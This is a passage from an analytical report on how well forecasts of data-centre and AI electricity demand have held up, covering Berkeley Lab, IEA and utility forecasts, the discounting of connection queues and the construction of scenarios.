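The best-known forecasts come from the energy and technology writers Peter Huber and Mark Mills, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Berkeley Lab and the IEA. The table compares these forecasts with later estimates. F is again the factor error.

| Forecast | Target | Value | Later estimate | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | US Internet, 1998 | 8% of electricity | 1% | 8 |
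| Huber and Mills, 1999 | All US computers, 1998 | 13% of electricity | 3% | 4.3 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | US digital economy, within a decade | 50% of electricity | Data centres alone: about 2% in 2010 | Far too high |
| EPA, 2007 | US, 2011 | 107 TWh if trends continued | Roughly 60–80 TWh | 1.3–1.8 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US, flat to 2020 | About 70 TWh | 76 TWh in 2018, then rising | 0.92 in 2018 |
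| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | US, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh (2026 projection) | Open |
| IEA, 2025 | World, 2030 | 945 TWh | 950 TWh (2026 projection) | Open |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US, 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | | Open |

Huber and Mills used a bottom-up calculation with very poor inputs. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes their reasoning that at least 100 million Internet nodes, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, add up to 290 TWh. That is 2,900 kWh per node a year, or a continuous draw of about 330 watts.

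Deciding what to count was also difficult. Berkeley Lab (2001) pointed out that Mills tried to separate the Internet's electricity use from that of office equipment, which may or may not be online. National statistics were another reason for doubt. Koomey's *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* reports that US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous four years, even though the economy grew faster.

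RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* explains that Mills had prepared the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by a coal-industry association. In a later Berkeley Lab paper, Koomey complained that the figures had become conventional wisdom despite his and his colleagues' efforts to refute them.

EPA had much better data. It estimated that US data centres used about 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as five years earlier, and expected use to almost double again by 2011, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Issues Its Final Report*. A U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet equates 10% of use in 2011 with 10.7 TWh, which puts the projection at 107 TWh.

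US data-centre electricity use in 2011 is uncertain. Slides from NASEO, an association of state energy officials, put it at nearly 80 TWh in 2010, about 2% of US electricity. Berkeley Lab found little growth after 2010 and estimated 2014 use at 70 TWh in its 2016 report and 58 TWh in its 2024 report. EPA's trend projection for 2011 was therefore probably 30–80% too high.

EPA also estimated that the best available technology could improve efficiency by as much as 70%. If that meant cutting electricity use by 70%, the total would have been about 32 TWh. The outcome fell between that figure and the trend projection, so EPA's range was more accurate than the trend projection that people usually quote.

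Berkeley Lab's 2016 projections, by contrast, were too low. In the main scenario, US data-centre electricity use stayed constant to 2020, and in the efficiency scenarios it fell. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of those scenarios.

The 2016 report underestimated growth, but its starting value was too high, which offset most of this error in its forecast for 2018. That forecast, about 70 TWh, was 8% too low. Berkeley Lab has since lowered its estimate for 2014, the starting year, from 70 to 58 TWh. A flat forecast from 58 TWh would have been 24% too low in 2018.

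Shehabi's slides for the Environmental Law Institute present these reports as a series of turning points. Electricity use had doubled before the 2007 report, then stayed nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. Growth resumed soon after Berkeley Lab projected more flat years. Extending the flat trend to 2023 would have produced a forecast of about 40% of the 176 TWh that Berkeley Lab estimated for that year.

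### Why growth stopped in the 2010s

Koomey and Masanet argue that the doubling of electricity use from 2000 to 2005 prompted companies to take efficiency seriously. Shehabi and colleagues list the results: better cooling and power management, more computation per unit of energy, busier servers, and servers that drew less power when idle. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to large, more efficient shared facilities, including the big cloud providers' "hyperscale" data centres.

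Improvements in cooling made a limited contribution to energy savings. Cooling and other infrastructure fell from 40% of US data-centre electricity use in 2014 to 30% in 2023, equivalent to a drop in PUE from about 1.67 to 1.43. That drop cuts electricity use by 14% for the same amount of computing. Most of the savings needed to offset rapid growth in digital services must have come from the computing equipment and how companies used it.

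These gains explain why forecasts based on traffic or past growth failed. If efficiency improves by 31% a year, computing can grow by 31% a year without using more electricity. A forecaster in 2007 would have needed to predict both the growth in demand and the improvement in efficiency.

Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies can't repeat the largest saving of the 2010s because they already build hyperscale facilities. The figures for cooling support him. Smith and colleagues estimate that US facilities serving AI had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all the overhead would save less than 13% of their electricity. Future savings will have to come mainly from better chips, smaller or better-designed models, and keeping servers busier.

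### Why growth came back

US data-centre electricity use began rising again in 2017. Shehabi and colleagues attribute the change to more servers and the spread of GPU servers for AI. Growth averaged about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% from 2018 to 2023.

They blame the failure of the 2016 scenarios on the rise of AI, which those scenarios left out. This is probably the main reason, but ordinary computing contributed too. Smith and colleagues estimate that the number of servers in use rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024. Only 4.2 million of the servers in 2024 had accelerators, so at least 10 million of the additional servers did not. Demand for ordinary computing therefore kept growing. Server counts alone can't show how much of the growth in electricity use came from AI, because accelerated servers use much more power each.

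AI has also become much more energy-efficient, but its electricity use has kept growing. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres nevertheless rose 50% in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to one fixed kind of task, the number of tasks would have grown at least 15-fold.

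The tasks people use AI for have changed. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Multiplying the energy of one chatbot query by the number of users therefore gives a poor forecast, because both the energy per query and the kind of query change quickly. Mytton adds that agents rely heavily on ordinary processors, memory and storage, so forecasters who count only GPUs will miss some of the demand.

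### What Berkeley Lab changed in 2026

The June 2026 update put US data-centre use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. This was near the low end of the range that Shehabi and colleagues had projected for 2024. Its main projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the 325–580 TWh range that they had projected for that year.

The projection for 2028 hardly moved, but several inputs changed a lot. Smith and colleagues made the following revisions.

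| Input | 2024 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators counted | GPUs | GPUs and custom AI chips |
| GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 | Higher | Lower |
| Newest Nvidia chip generation | H100 | B300 |
| Utilisation for inference | 40% | Rising to 20% by 2030 |
| Life of accelerated servers | 5.7 years from 2023 | 5 years |

Custom chips made up 27% of about seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. Counting them raised the estimate, as did the higher power of newer chips. Lower GPU shipments, lower utilisation and shorter server lives reduced it. The two projections therefore agree partly because these changes offset each other, so their agreement supports the 2024 model less than it seems to.

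The correction to utilisation was particularly large. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that companies keep enough servers for peak demand, so many are underused at other times. In the worked example, using the old figure of 40% for inference would raise the total by 23%.

Smith and colleagues still have little measured data on how much power servers use. They found no verifiable figures for typical inference utilisation, and experts disagreed about idle power. Some suggested it could reach 50% of rated power in AI data centres, because operators keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported 20%.

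The uncertainty range for 2030, 521–843 TWh, also deserves some caution. Its upper end is 1.6 times its lower end, compared with 1.8 times for the 2024 report's range for 2028, even though 2030 is further away. The range is narrower partly because Smith and colleagues stopped varying PUE and the power of servers at full load, as they considered the measurements and simulations behind them reliable. They also left out major changes in technology, markets, regulation or the availability of grid power.

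### The IEA's projection for the world

The IEA estimates that data-centre electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, in line with the projection it made that year. It has since raised its central projection for 2030 by only 5 TWh.

A single year is a weak test, however. Growth at the previous rate of 12% would have given 465 TWh for 2025, which is 4% below the new estimate, and estimates of past totals are uncertain by more than 4%. The IEA also produced both the projection and the estimate used to check it.

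Investment and the number of planned data centres both rose, but the central projection barely moved, partly because developers are short of grid connections, electrical equipment and chips. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Because of such shortages, it considers aggressive growth before 2030 less likely and high growth afterwards more likely.

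The IEA and Berkeley Lab give similar estimates of US data-centre electricity use in 2024 but very different projections for 2030. The IEA estimated 2024 use at 183 TWh, 5% below Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh. For 2030, the IEA's 2025 report projected 426 TWh, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab project 649 TWh, about 50% more. Smith and colleagues describe the methods as broadly consistent and point to different assumptions about shipments of servers and accelerators.

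This disagreement affects the world total. The IEA's 2025 report implies that data centres outside the US will use about 519 TWh in 2030. Adding Berkeley Lab's US projection of 649 TWh gives 1,168 TWh, 23% more than the IEA's current world projection of 950 TWh. If the 649 TWh and 950 TWh projections are both right, the rest of the world would use only 301 TWh in 2030, not much more than the 232 TWh implied by the IEA's figures for 2024.

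### How certain past totals are

Recent estimates for the US are similar. Besides the 183 and 192 TWh figures for 2024, Mytton cites a range of 177–192 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded research body. The 183 and 192 TWh estimates could share errors because the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world. EPRI's range is more useful as a check because it starts from data-centre projects instead of equipment shipments.

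Estimates for past years have been revised more than the agreement among current estimates suggests. Berkeley Lab (2025) puts electricity use in 2014 at 58 TWh, 17% below the laboratory's 2016 estimate, because the researchers had learned more about the equipment.

Shehabi and colleagues attribute about a third of the reduction to revised figures for servers. New data showed slightly fewer shipments, and more servers in small data centres, where they do less work and draw less power. The 2016 bottom-up model had also extrapolated growth in the power of high-end servers over many years, and arrived at values higher than those of any server that manufacturers later shipped. Lower overheads for cooling and power supply reduced the estimate further.

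The estimate for 2023 has also changed. Shehabi and colleagues put the total at 176 TWh, but Smith and colleagues' figures of 192 TWh for 2024 and 14% growth imply about 168 TWh for 2023. A forecast of 176 TWh for 2023 would have been judged exactly right in 2024 but about 5% too high in 2026.

The choice of what to count can change an estimate more than later revisions do. Berkeley Lab excludes cryptocurrency mining from its data-centre totals. Shehabi and colleagues cite a US Energy Information Administration estimate that mining used about 70 TWh in the US in 2023. Including it would have raised their total for that year by 40%.

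AI's share is less certain than the total. Koomey and Masanet cite an IEA estimate that AI work on accelerated servers used about 15% of data-centre electricity worldwide in 2024. Of a total of 415 TWh, that is roughly 62 TWh. If those servers used 28% more power than the IEA assumed, the total would rise only 4%.

That advantage disappears as AI grows. In Smith and colleagues' main case, AI servers account for 55% of US data-centre electricity in 2030, excluding their share of cooling. At that level, a large error in the estimate for AI servers also makes the estimate for the whole industry substantially wrong.

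Analysts also define AI's share differently. It can cover accelerated servers, all servers used for AI, or whole data centres built mainly for AI. Smith and colleagues include some AI servers without accelerators. They also assign all custom AI chips in the global data to the US, although Google, for example, offers its chips in data centres in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. They had no data on how many chips to subtract for locations outside the US.

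### Is IT's electricity use habitually exaggerated?

Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet have long argued that people exaggerate the electricity use of information technology. In his 2026 slides, Koomey lists as examples the claims by Huber and Mills, exaggerated claims about the growth of Internet traffic, and an estimate that a wireless handheld organiser used as much electricity as a refrigerator. He says the organiser estimate was about 2,000 times too high.

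They attribute this to analysts noticing growth in demand more easily than growth in efficiency. A new service attracts attention, while improvements in chips, software and cooling are gradual and spread over many companies. Repetition then makes weak figures seem established. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026) advises researchers and policymakers not to cite "amazing factoids" until they have analysed the claims themselves.

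The history gives this argument considerable support, but Koomey's list consists of overestimates, so it can't show how often people underestimate. Mytton's more systematic review examined 258 estimates from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources, one of which was Berkeley Lab. This is good evidence that many of the field's estimates were poor, but not that they all erred in the same direction.

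The 2016 report, which Koomey and Masanet co-wrote, is the strongest evidence that researchers took the lesson about efficiency too far. None of its scenarios included a large new source of demand, and by the 2024 report's estimates, US data-centre electricity use tripled between 2014 and 2023. Efficiency had offset growth for several years, but expecting it to continue doing so was still extrapolating a trend.

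*Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025) argues that efficiency causes electricity use to rise. A smartphone as efficient as a 1984 computer would need more electricity than a large building, so billions of people can own smartphones only because computing became more efficient. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When a resource is used more efficiently, people may use so much more of the service it provides that total consumption of the resource rises.

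Koomey and Masanet reply that AI's electricity use is growing because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because efficiency has improved. The two explanations are hard to separate, since cheaper computation helps a technology spread. But efficiency does not inevitably raise total consumption. In the 2010s, computing became much more efficient and people used far more of it, yet its electricity use hardly changed. Forecasters have to estimate how fast demand and efficiency will each grow, and they can't derive those rates from the Jevons paradox or a history of exaggeration.

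Koomey expects current mainstream US forecasts to turn out to be near the high end of the plausible range. He points out that companies sell AI services for less than they cost to provide, that power supply is limited, and that smaller models might replace some of the largest ones. Mytton is also sceptical of the highest projections, because companies have a strong incentive to save energy. But US data-centre electricity use is already growing quickly, and Smith and colleagues expect it to have risen 22% in 2025.

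Koomey also wants forecasters to consider scenarios in which AI's direct electricity use eventually declines. Smith and colleagues model only current industry trends, so even their lowest case for 2030 is 2.7 times the 2024 total. Ten years earlier, Berkeley Lab's scenarios all showed flat or falling use for much the same reason.

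## Utility forecasts of demand from data centres

Researchers can estimate a country's data-centre electricity use by counting equipment, but a utility also needs to know where the equipment will go. It needs enough power plants and lines in its territory to meet peak demand, the highest demand of the year. Utilities therefore forecast mainly in gigawatts (GW). A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

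Utilities can forecast demand from homes and small businesses using statistical models fitted to long records. Many of the new facilities have little historical data, as *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out, so forecasters start from developers' requests for power instead. A data centre developer applies to the local utility, which puts the project in a connection queue and studies what the grid would need to serve it.

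### From requests to a forecast

A request commits the developer to very little. In Texas, a company can join the queue by filling out an information form (Texas Public Radio, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*, 2026). Some developers also "queue shop", which means they apply to several utilities and withdraw the applications that become slow or expensive (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*).

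A careful forecaster lists the requests, removes duplicates, and then discounts each remaining project for the chance that it fails, starts late or draws less power than the developer asked for:

$$L(t) = \sum_i S_i \, p_i \, r_i(t) \, u_i$$

L is the expected demand at time t. For each project i, S is the requested power, p is the probability of completion, r is the share of the ramp-up finished by time t, and u is the share of its contracted power that the finished data centre draws. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, lists much the same factors and adds the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand and is used to convert gigawatts into yearly electricity use.

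Suppose developers ask a utility for 10 GW by the summer of 2030. The probabilities and ramp-up shares below are illustrative, but the 50% in the last row comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT found that data centres ultimately reached only about half the load they had requested, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty*.

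| Step | Under construction (GW) | Advanced planning (GW) | Early planning (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Duplicates removed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Probability of completion: 95%, 60%, 15% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Ramp-up finished by 2030: 100%, 75%, 50% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Share of contracted power drawn: 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.55 |

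A utility that counted every request in full would forecast more than six times the expected demand. Early-stage projects make up half the requests but only a tenth of the expected demand, so doubling their chance of completion raises the total by 10%. If projects draw 80% of the power they request instead of 50%, the total rises by 60%, because that share applies to every project.

Most of the evidence on how much power data centres draw comes from older facilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecast made for ERCOT by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, used meter data from 54 data centres. Among those that had operated for at least four and a half years, average peak demand levelled off at 40–50% of the authorised connection after about two years. Only six of the 54 were large AI facilities, so ERCOT's figure of one half may be too low for the projects now in the queue.

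Data centres also don't all peak when the grid does. In Rosenberg and colleagues' main case, data centres in Texas have 48 GW of installed capacity in 2035 but add only 14.1 GW to demand on summer afternoons, when the grid is busiest. The capacity figures include cryptocurrency mines, which can cut almost all their demand when electricity prices rise.

The hardest step is removing duplicate requests. A utility can spot two requests for the same site in its own queue, but it usually can't see whether the developer has also applied to a neighbouring utility. In a 2025 report funded by Nvidia, Koomey and two colleagues noted that only regional or national tracking could solve this, and that none was publicly available.

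### The record in federal filings

US utilities and grid operators report their demand and forecasts each year to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714. Koomey and his colleagues compiled the filings of 14 utilities and grid operators that together accounted for about three-quarters of US generation in 2023. From 2009 to 2023, actual generation rose slowly and the projections were typically too high. These years overlap with the long period when efficiency held down data-centre electricity use and total demand was nearly flat.

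Georgia Power, the main utility in Georgia, has a more mixed record. In *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues compared its forecasts of peak demand with actual peaks. The forecasts from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high, while those from 2017 until after the start of the pandemic were close. In 2023 the company again forecast steep growth, with generation up about 75% by 2033.

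The most recent forecasts that can be checked were slightly too low. In 2022, utilities together expected summer peak demand to rise 18 GW by 2025, from 804 to 822 GW. Wilson and colleagues give the "actual" 2025 peak as 829 GW, although that figure comes from forecasts filed in 2025. By that measure, the 2022 forecast was 7 GW too low, which is more than a quarter of the growth but less than 1% of the total.

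The forecast error in Texas was much larger. ERCOT's 2022 filing forecast a 2030 peak of 85.2 GW. Demand passed that level in August 2023, seven years early, and reached more than 91 GW in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Texas power grid faces rising demand*. Unusual heat can push a single summer's peak above a sound forecast, but the 2026 record was already 7% above the peak forecast for 2030.

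Utilities have since raised their forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand, from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 90 GW of the latest figure to data centres.

Electricity use has not yet grown as fast as utilities forecast. Their 2025 filings imply growth of 5.7% a year to 2030, or 32% in total. The US Energy Information Administration expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). If the agency is right, use would have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total.

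Part of that gap may come from how utilities convert peaks into yearly use. The filings imply a load factor of 96% for new demand, meaning that average demand would be 96% of the peak. Dominion, the largest utility in Virginia, reported 82% for its large data centres in 2024. At 80%, the same 166 GW would add about 17% less electricity use over a year. Electric heating and other off-peak uses could explain some of the difference, but Wilson told Utility Dive that some forecasts used "unrealistically high load factors for the new large loads".

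### What the checks removed

Forecasters can compare developers' requests with the supply of chips, charge developers to stay in the queue, or use past experience to discount requests. These checks have reduced forecasts by very different amounts.

| Check | What it applied to | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | US data-centre growth to 2030 | 28% (90 to 65 GW) |
| Tariff at AEP Ohio | Requests in the queue | 57% (30 to 13 GW) |
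| ERCOT's delay and discount | Requested load counted for 2030 | 63% |
| PJM's commitment rule, with other changes | Whole summer peak in 2028 | 2.6% (4.4 GW) |

Expected chip shipments provide a check on utilities' forecasts because chip supply limits how much power data centres can use. In mid-2024 the investment bank TD Cowen used these shipments to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030. Wilson and colleagues compared this with the utilities' 90 GW and concluded that the filings probably overstate data-centre growth by about 25 GW. A database of projects also gave a lower figure than the utilities, with about 60 GW due to open before 2029. London Economics (2025), a consultancy, concluded that global chip supply could not meet US load-growth projections.

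An excess of 25 GW would make the data-centre forecast almost 40% too high, but it would make the forecast of about 980 GW for total peak demand in 2030 less than 3% too high.

The 65 GW is also a forecast of shipments rather than a physical limit, and it is becoming outdated. EPRI's *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026) reports that EPRI raised its projections by about 60% between 2024 and early 2026. Its low scenario counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, while its high scenario counts all projects in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. EPRI's range for computing capacity rises from 35–44 GW in 2024 to 56–132 GW in 2030. The utilities' 90 GW is therefore about equal to the growth in the high scenario, even before any discount for power that data centres reserve but don't draw. This supports the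 view that the filings are too high, but 25 GW is only a rough estimate of the excess.

Each utility's forecast may look reasonable by itself even if the combined demand would require more chips than manufacturers can make, so chip supply can't show which utility is wrong.

Deposits and tariffs apply to individual requests. AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, had 30 GW of data-centre requests, nearly three times its usual peak demand of 10.5 GW. In 2025 the state's regulator approved a tariff that requires developers to show they can pay, cover non-refundable study fees, and pay for up to 85% of their contracted capacity even if they use less. The queue shrank to 13 GW, and developers signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW. RMI found that AEP Ohio's demand forecast for 2030 fell by about a third, and that of Indiana Michigan Power, which introduced similar terms, by about half.

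Many developers withdrew rather than pay to keep their place in AEP Ohio's queue, but they may not have given up on their projects. Some may build in another state, which would make AEP Ohio's forecast more accurate but leave national demand unchanged.

ERCOT bases its discounts on how earlier requests turned out. Large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 connected about 220 days late on average, and the data centres among them drew about half the power they had requested. ERCOT's 2025 forecast therefore delays contracted projects by 180 days and halves the requested load. After these adjustments, the total for 2030 includes 37% of requests.

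A fixed discount is too small if later requests are less serious than earlier ones. Rosenberg and colleagues found that ERCOT applied its experience with projects from 2022–2024 to a list that included many large projects due between 2027 and 2032, most of which had no information to verify them. Their own forecast stays close to ERCOT's until 2027 and then grows much more slowly.

In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast of peak demand in 2032 reached 367.8 GW, about four times the record. Large customers accounted for more than 250 GW. ERCOT said the forecast was wrong because so many data centres had requested connections prematurely. Its procedures suited a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025.

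By July, ERCOT had lowered its forecast of peak demand in 2032 to about 175 GW (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT*). If the rest of the forecast stayed the same, ERCOT kept only about a quarter of the load it had previously forecast from large customers. Peak demand would still have to grow by more than 11% a year to reach the lower figure. ERCOT is also starting to study projects in batches, and the first batch is limited to data centres that have secured land and financing.

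PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia and much of Ohio, changed how it counts projects in its forecast. It now counts projects due within three years only if the developer has a service agreement or a construction commitment. It discounts later projects that have not reached certain milestones, such as control of a site. In late 2025, Wilson and colleagues expected PJM to add as much as 27 GW to its 2030 forecast. Instead, PJM's January 2026 forecast was lower than the previous year's for every year until at least 2032, according to POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*.

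The stricter rule explains only part of that cut. For summer 2026, large customers account for 0.7 percentage points of the 1.6% reduction, and most of the rest comes from revised assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles. Although PJM became more cautious about the years in which projects need firm commitments, it became more optimistic about the other years and raised its forecast of average growth in the summer peak over ten years from 3.1% to 3.6% a year.

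### Who pays for a wrong forecast

Utilities in the Southeast own power plants and can charge customers for the cost of new ones plus a profit. Manickaraj and colleagues argue that this rewards high forecasts, because customers pay even if the plants aren't needed. Grid operators such as ERCOT and PJM don't own power plants, so they lack this motive, but they rely partly on figures from utilities that may have it.

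To test utilities' forecasts for the Southeast, Manickaraj and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with growth rates drawn from 15 published forecasts. The utilities expect data-centre capacity to triple from 4.3 GW in 2025 to 13 GW in 2030, which is more than in the vast majority of the simulations. However, the published growth rates are for the whole country or the world, and the simulations assume the Southeast will grow at the same pace. Georgia may be attracting more than its share of projects, in which case the utilities could be right even if all 15 published forecasts are also right.

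Planners argue that too little capacity does more harm than too much. In August 2020, a heatwave pushed California's demand above the level planners had prepared for. Together with other problems, this led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and a typical overhead transmission line takes more than ten, so a utility that forecasts too little demand can't quickly add the missing capacity.

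This argument can be made exact. Suppose each gigawatt of shortfall costs c_s and each gigawatt of excess costs c_e. Adding one more gigawatt to the plan helps if demand turns out higher than planned, and wastes money otherwise. The expected cost is lowest at the plan x* for which

$$\Pr(\text{demand} \le x^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}$$

If a shortfall costs three times as much as an excess, the utility should plan for the 75th percentile of its forecast. It will then build more than it needs three times out of four, even if its forecast is well calibrated. A history of plans that exceeded actual demand could therefore reflect either careful planning or self-interest.

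The formula also explains the critics' concern. A utility that can charge customers for unneeded plants loses almost nothing by building too many, so its own best plan is near the top of the range, even if a lower one would be better for customers. Minimum bills reduce this conflict by making data centres pay for much of the capacity they reserve. Publishing the expected value separately from the planning target would also help outsiders check the forecast without confusing it with the safety margin.

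Overestimating demand can be very expensive. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing 7% a year, as it had for two decades. A public power agency in Washington state began building five nuclear plants. After the energy shocks of the mid-1970s, demand fell far short of the forecasts, and the agency finished only one of the plants. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, and some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

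### Demand that arrives late

If a data centre hasn't connected to the grid by its forecast year, the developer may have abandoned it, or may still be building it or waiting for power. The forecast for that year is wrong in either case, but the utility will need a power plant for the project later only if it is delayed rather than abandoned.

Rosenberg and colleagues' forecast for Texas shows how much project timing can affect a forecast's accuracy. In their main case, the data centres already planned or under construction in 2025 bring installed capacity to 35.8 GW in 2027. Their low case, which delays projects by one to two years and allows for some failures, gives 19.4 GW. If the low case came true, the main case would be 84% too high for 2027. By 2030 the two cases are practically identical, at 44.8 GW.

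Delays are already common. According to RMI, JP Morgan found in May 2026 that more than 60% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. Developers in Texas told Rosenberg and colleagues that construction takes one and a half to two and a half years, so very little of the unstarted capacity is likely to open on time.

Many of the causes are unrelated to demand for computing. London Economics lists shortages of equipment for gas-fired plants and local opposition to data centres. In Texas, the consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of the large new loads seeking a connection will not have matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

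Such limits can make a low forecast fulfil itself. If a utility expects little growth and builds little, data centres can't connect, and demand stays close to the forecast. Bank of America's analysts expect data-centre demand to exceed the capacity utilities plan to add by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). If they are right, low grid demand in 2030 would not prove that developers wanted little power.

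Some of the demand may also bypass the grid. Of the planned data centres tracked by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, only 9% include their own power generation, but those 9% account for a third of the capacity. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western US, no longer counts new data centres in its forecast because it expects them to supply their own power.

To separate these cases, a utility has to follow each request until the project opens or the developer abandons it. ERCOT's backtest could correct for both delay and power drawn because it measured them separately. Georgia Power publishes the status of its projects every quarter. In May 2026 its pipeline for 2032 exceeded 68 GW, about four times its record peak, but more than 60 GW of that was still under technical review without any binding commitment. Those projects are too uncertain to classify as either real or delayed demand.

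### Strong local growth, modest national growth

US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, stresses that this growth is uneven. Of four major Ohio utilities, only AEP Ohio has seen significant growth in recent years. Demand has risen much faster in the PJM and ERCOT regions than elsewhere, and many states have had no growth.

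Data centres cluster near fibre-optic cables, existing data centres and available power. They already use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and the share reaches 39–57% in EPRI's scenarios for 2030. In seven other states, including Arizona, Indiana and Nevada, the share could exceed 20%. Forecasts of new demand are also concentrated, with ERCOT alone accounting for about a third of the 166 GW in the 2025 filings.

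Local forecasts are much harder than national ones because developers can choose between utilities' territories. A 1 GW data centre equals almost 10% of AEP Ohio's usual peak but only about 0.1% of the country's. If its developer decides to build in Texas instead, AEP Ohio's forecast will be almost 10% too high and ERCOT's about 1% too low, while a national forecast will still be right.

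## How a scenario set is built from parameters and cut down

A utility has to plan for one level of peak demand, even though the projects in its queue could turn out in many ways. If 22 projects can each either open or fail, there are more than four million combinations. Possibilities multiply in the same way in scenario studies, which publish several futures instead of one. These studies combine a few uncertain inputs in many ways and then keep only a handful of the results.

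### From parameters to outcomes

The analyst first chooses the parameters, the uncertain inputs that seem likely to affect the outcome most. Each parameter gets either a few levels, such as low, medium and high, or a probability distribution. The analyst then combines the parameters and uses a parametric model to compute an outcome for each combination. If k parameters have n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_k levels, the number of combinations is

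$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

When parameters are given as distributions, the possible combinations are unlimited, so analysts take a sample. *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems* (Soroudi and Amraee, 2019) describes Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for each parameter, computes the outcome and repeats this many times. Forecasters who multiply growth rates use such samples to produce a distribution for a single date. Scenario authors instead choose a few combinations and present each as a separate future.

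Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, use levels to project the world's AI electricity use in 2030. They first estimate the energy needed to train a model of a given size, using a curve fitted to 26 models. They then scale up a year's training energy to a total:

$$E = E_{\text{train}} \times (1+\rho) \times \text{PUE} \times \mu$$

ρ is the energy used for inference divided by the energy used for training, PUE is the data centre's overhead, and μ allows for energy used outside the data centre. All four scenarios use ρ = 50, PUE = 1.3 and μ = 10, and differ in the other three inputs.

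| Scenario | Growth in model size per year | Energy saved by better hardware per year | Large training runs per year | AI electricity in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 10% | 20 | 1,436 |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 12 | 134 |
| High Efficiency | 30% | 30% | 8 | 24 |
| Green AI | 20% | 35% | 5 | 7 |

The highest total is about 200 times the lowest. This range can be broken down by input, because compounding the inputs over five years closely reproduces the ratios between the published totals. Growth in model size accounts for a factor of about 9, hardware for about 5 and the number of training runs for 4.

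From each scenario to the next, all three inputs change in the direction that lowers electricity use. Four levels of three inputs allow 64 combinations, and the four scenarios leave out the 60 that mix levels. If model growth and training frequency matched Baseline but hardware improved as fast as in Green AI, the total would be about 280 TWh, twice the Moderate figure. That mixture is plausible, since AI's electricity use has recently grown fast despite large gains in efficiency. The two lowest scenarios look less likely, because both are below the roughly 62 TWh that the IEA estimates AI work on accelerated servers used in 2024.

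The inputs held constant across all four scenarios also strongly affect the totals. When Chen and colleagues varied ρ from 20 to 100 and μ from 5 to 20, the Moderate total ranged from 27.6 to 530.4 TWh. Varying them the same way in the other scenarios would widen the full range to about 1.5–5,700 TWh. Raising PUE from 1.1 to 1.6 would increase the totals by only 45%, so holding PUE constant leaves out much less of the range.

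### Small grids

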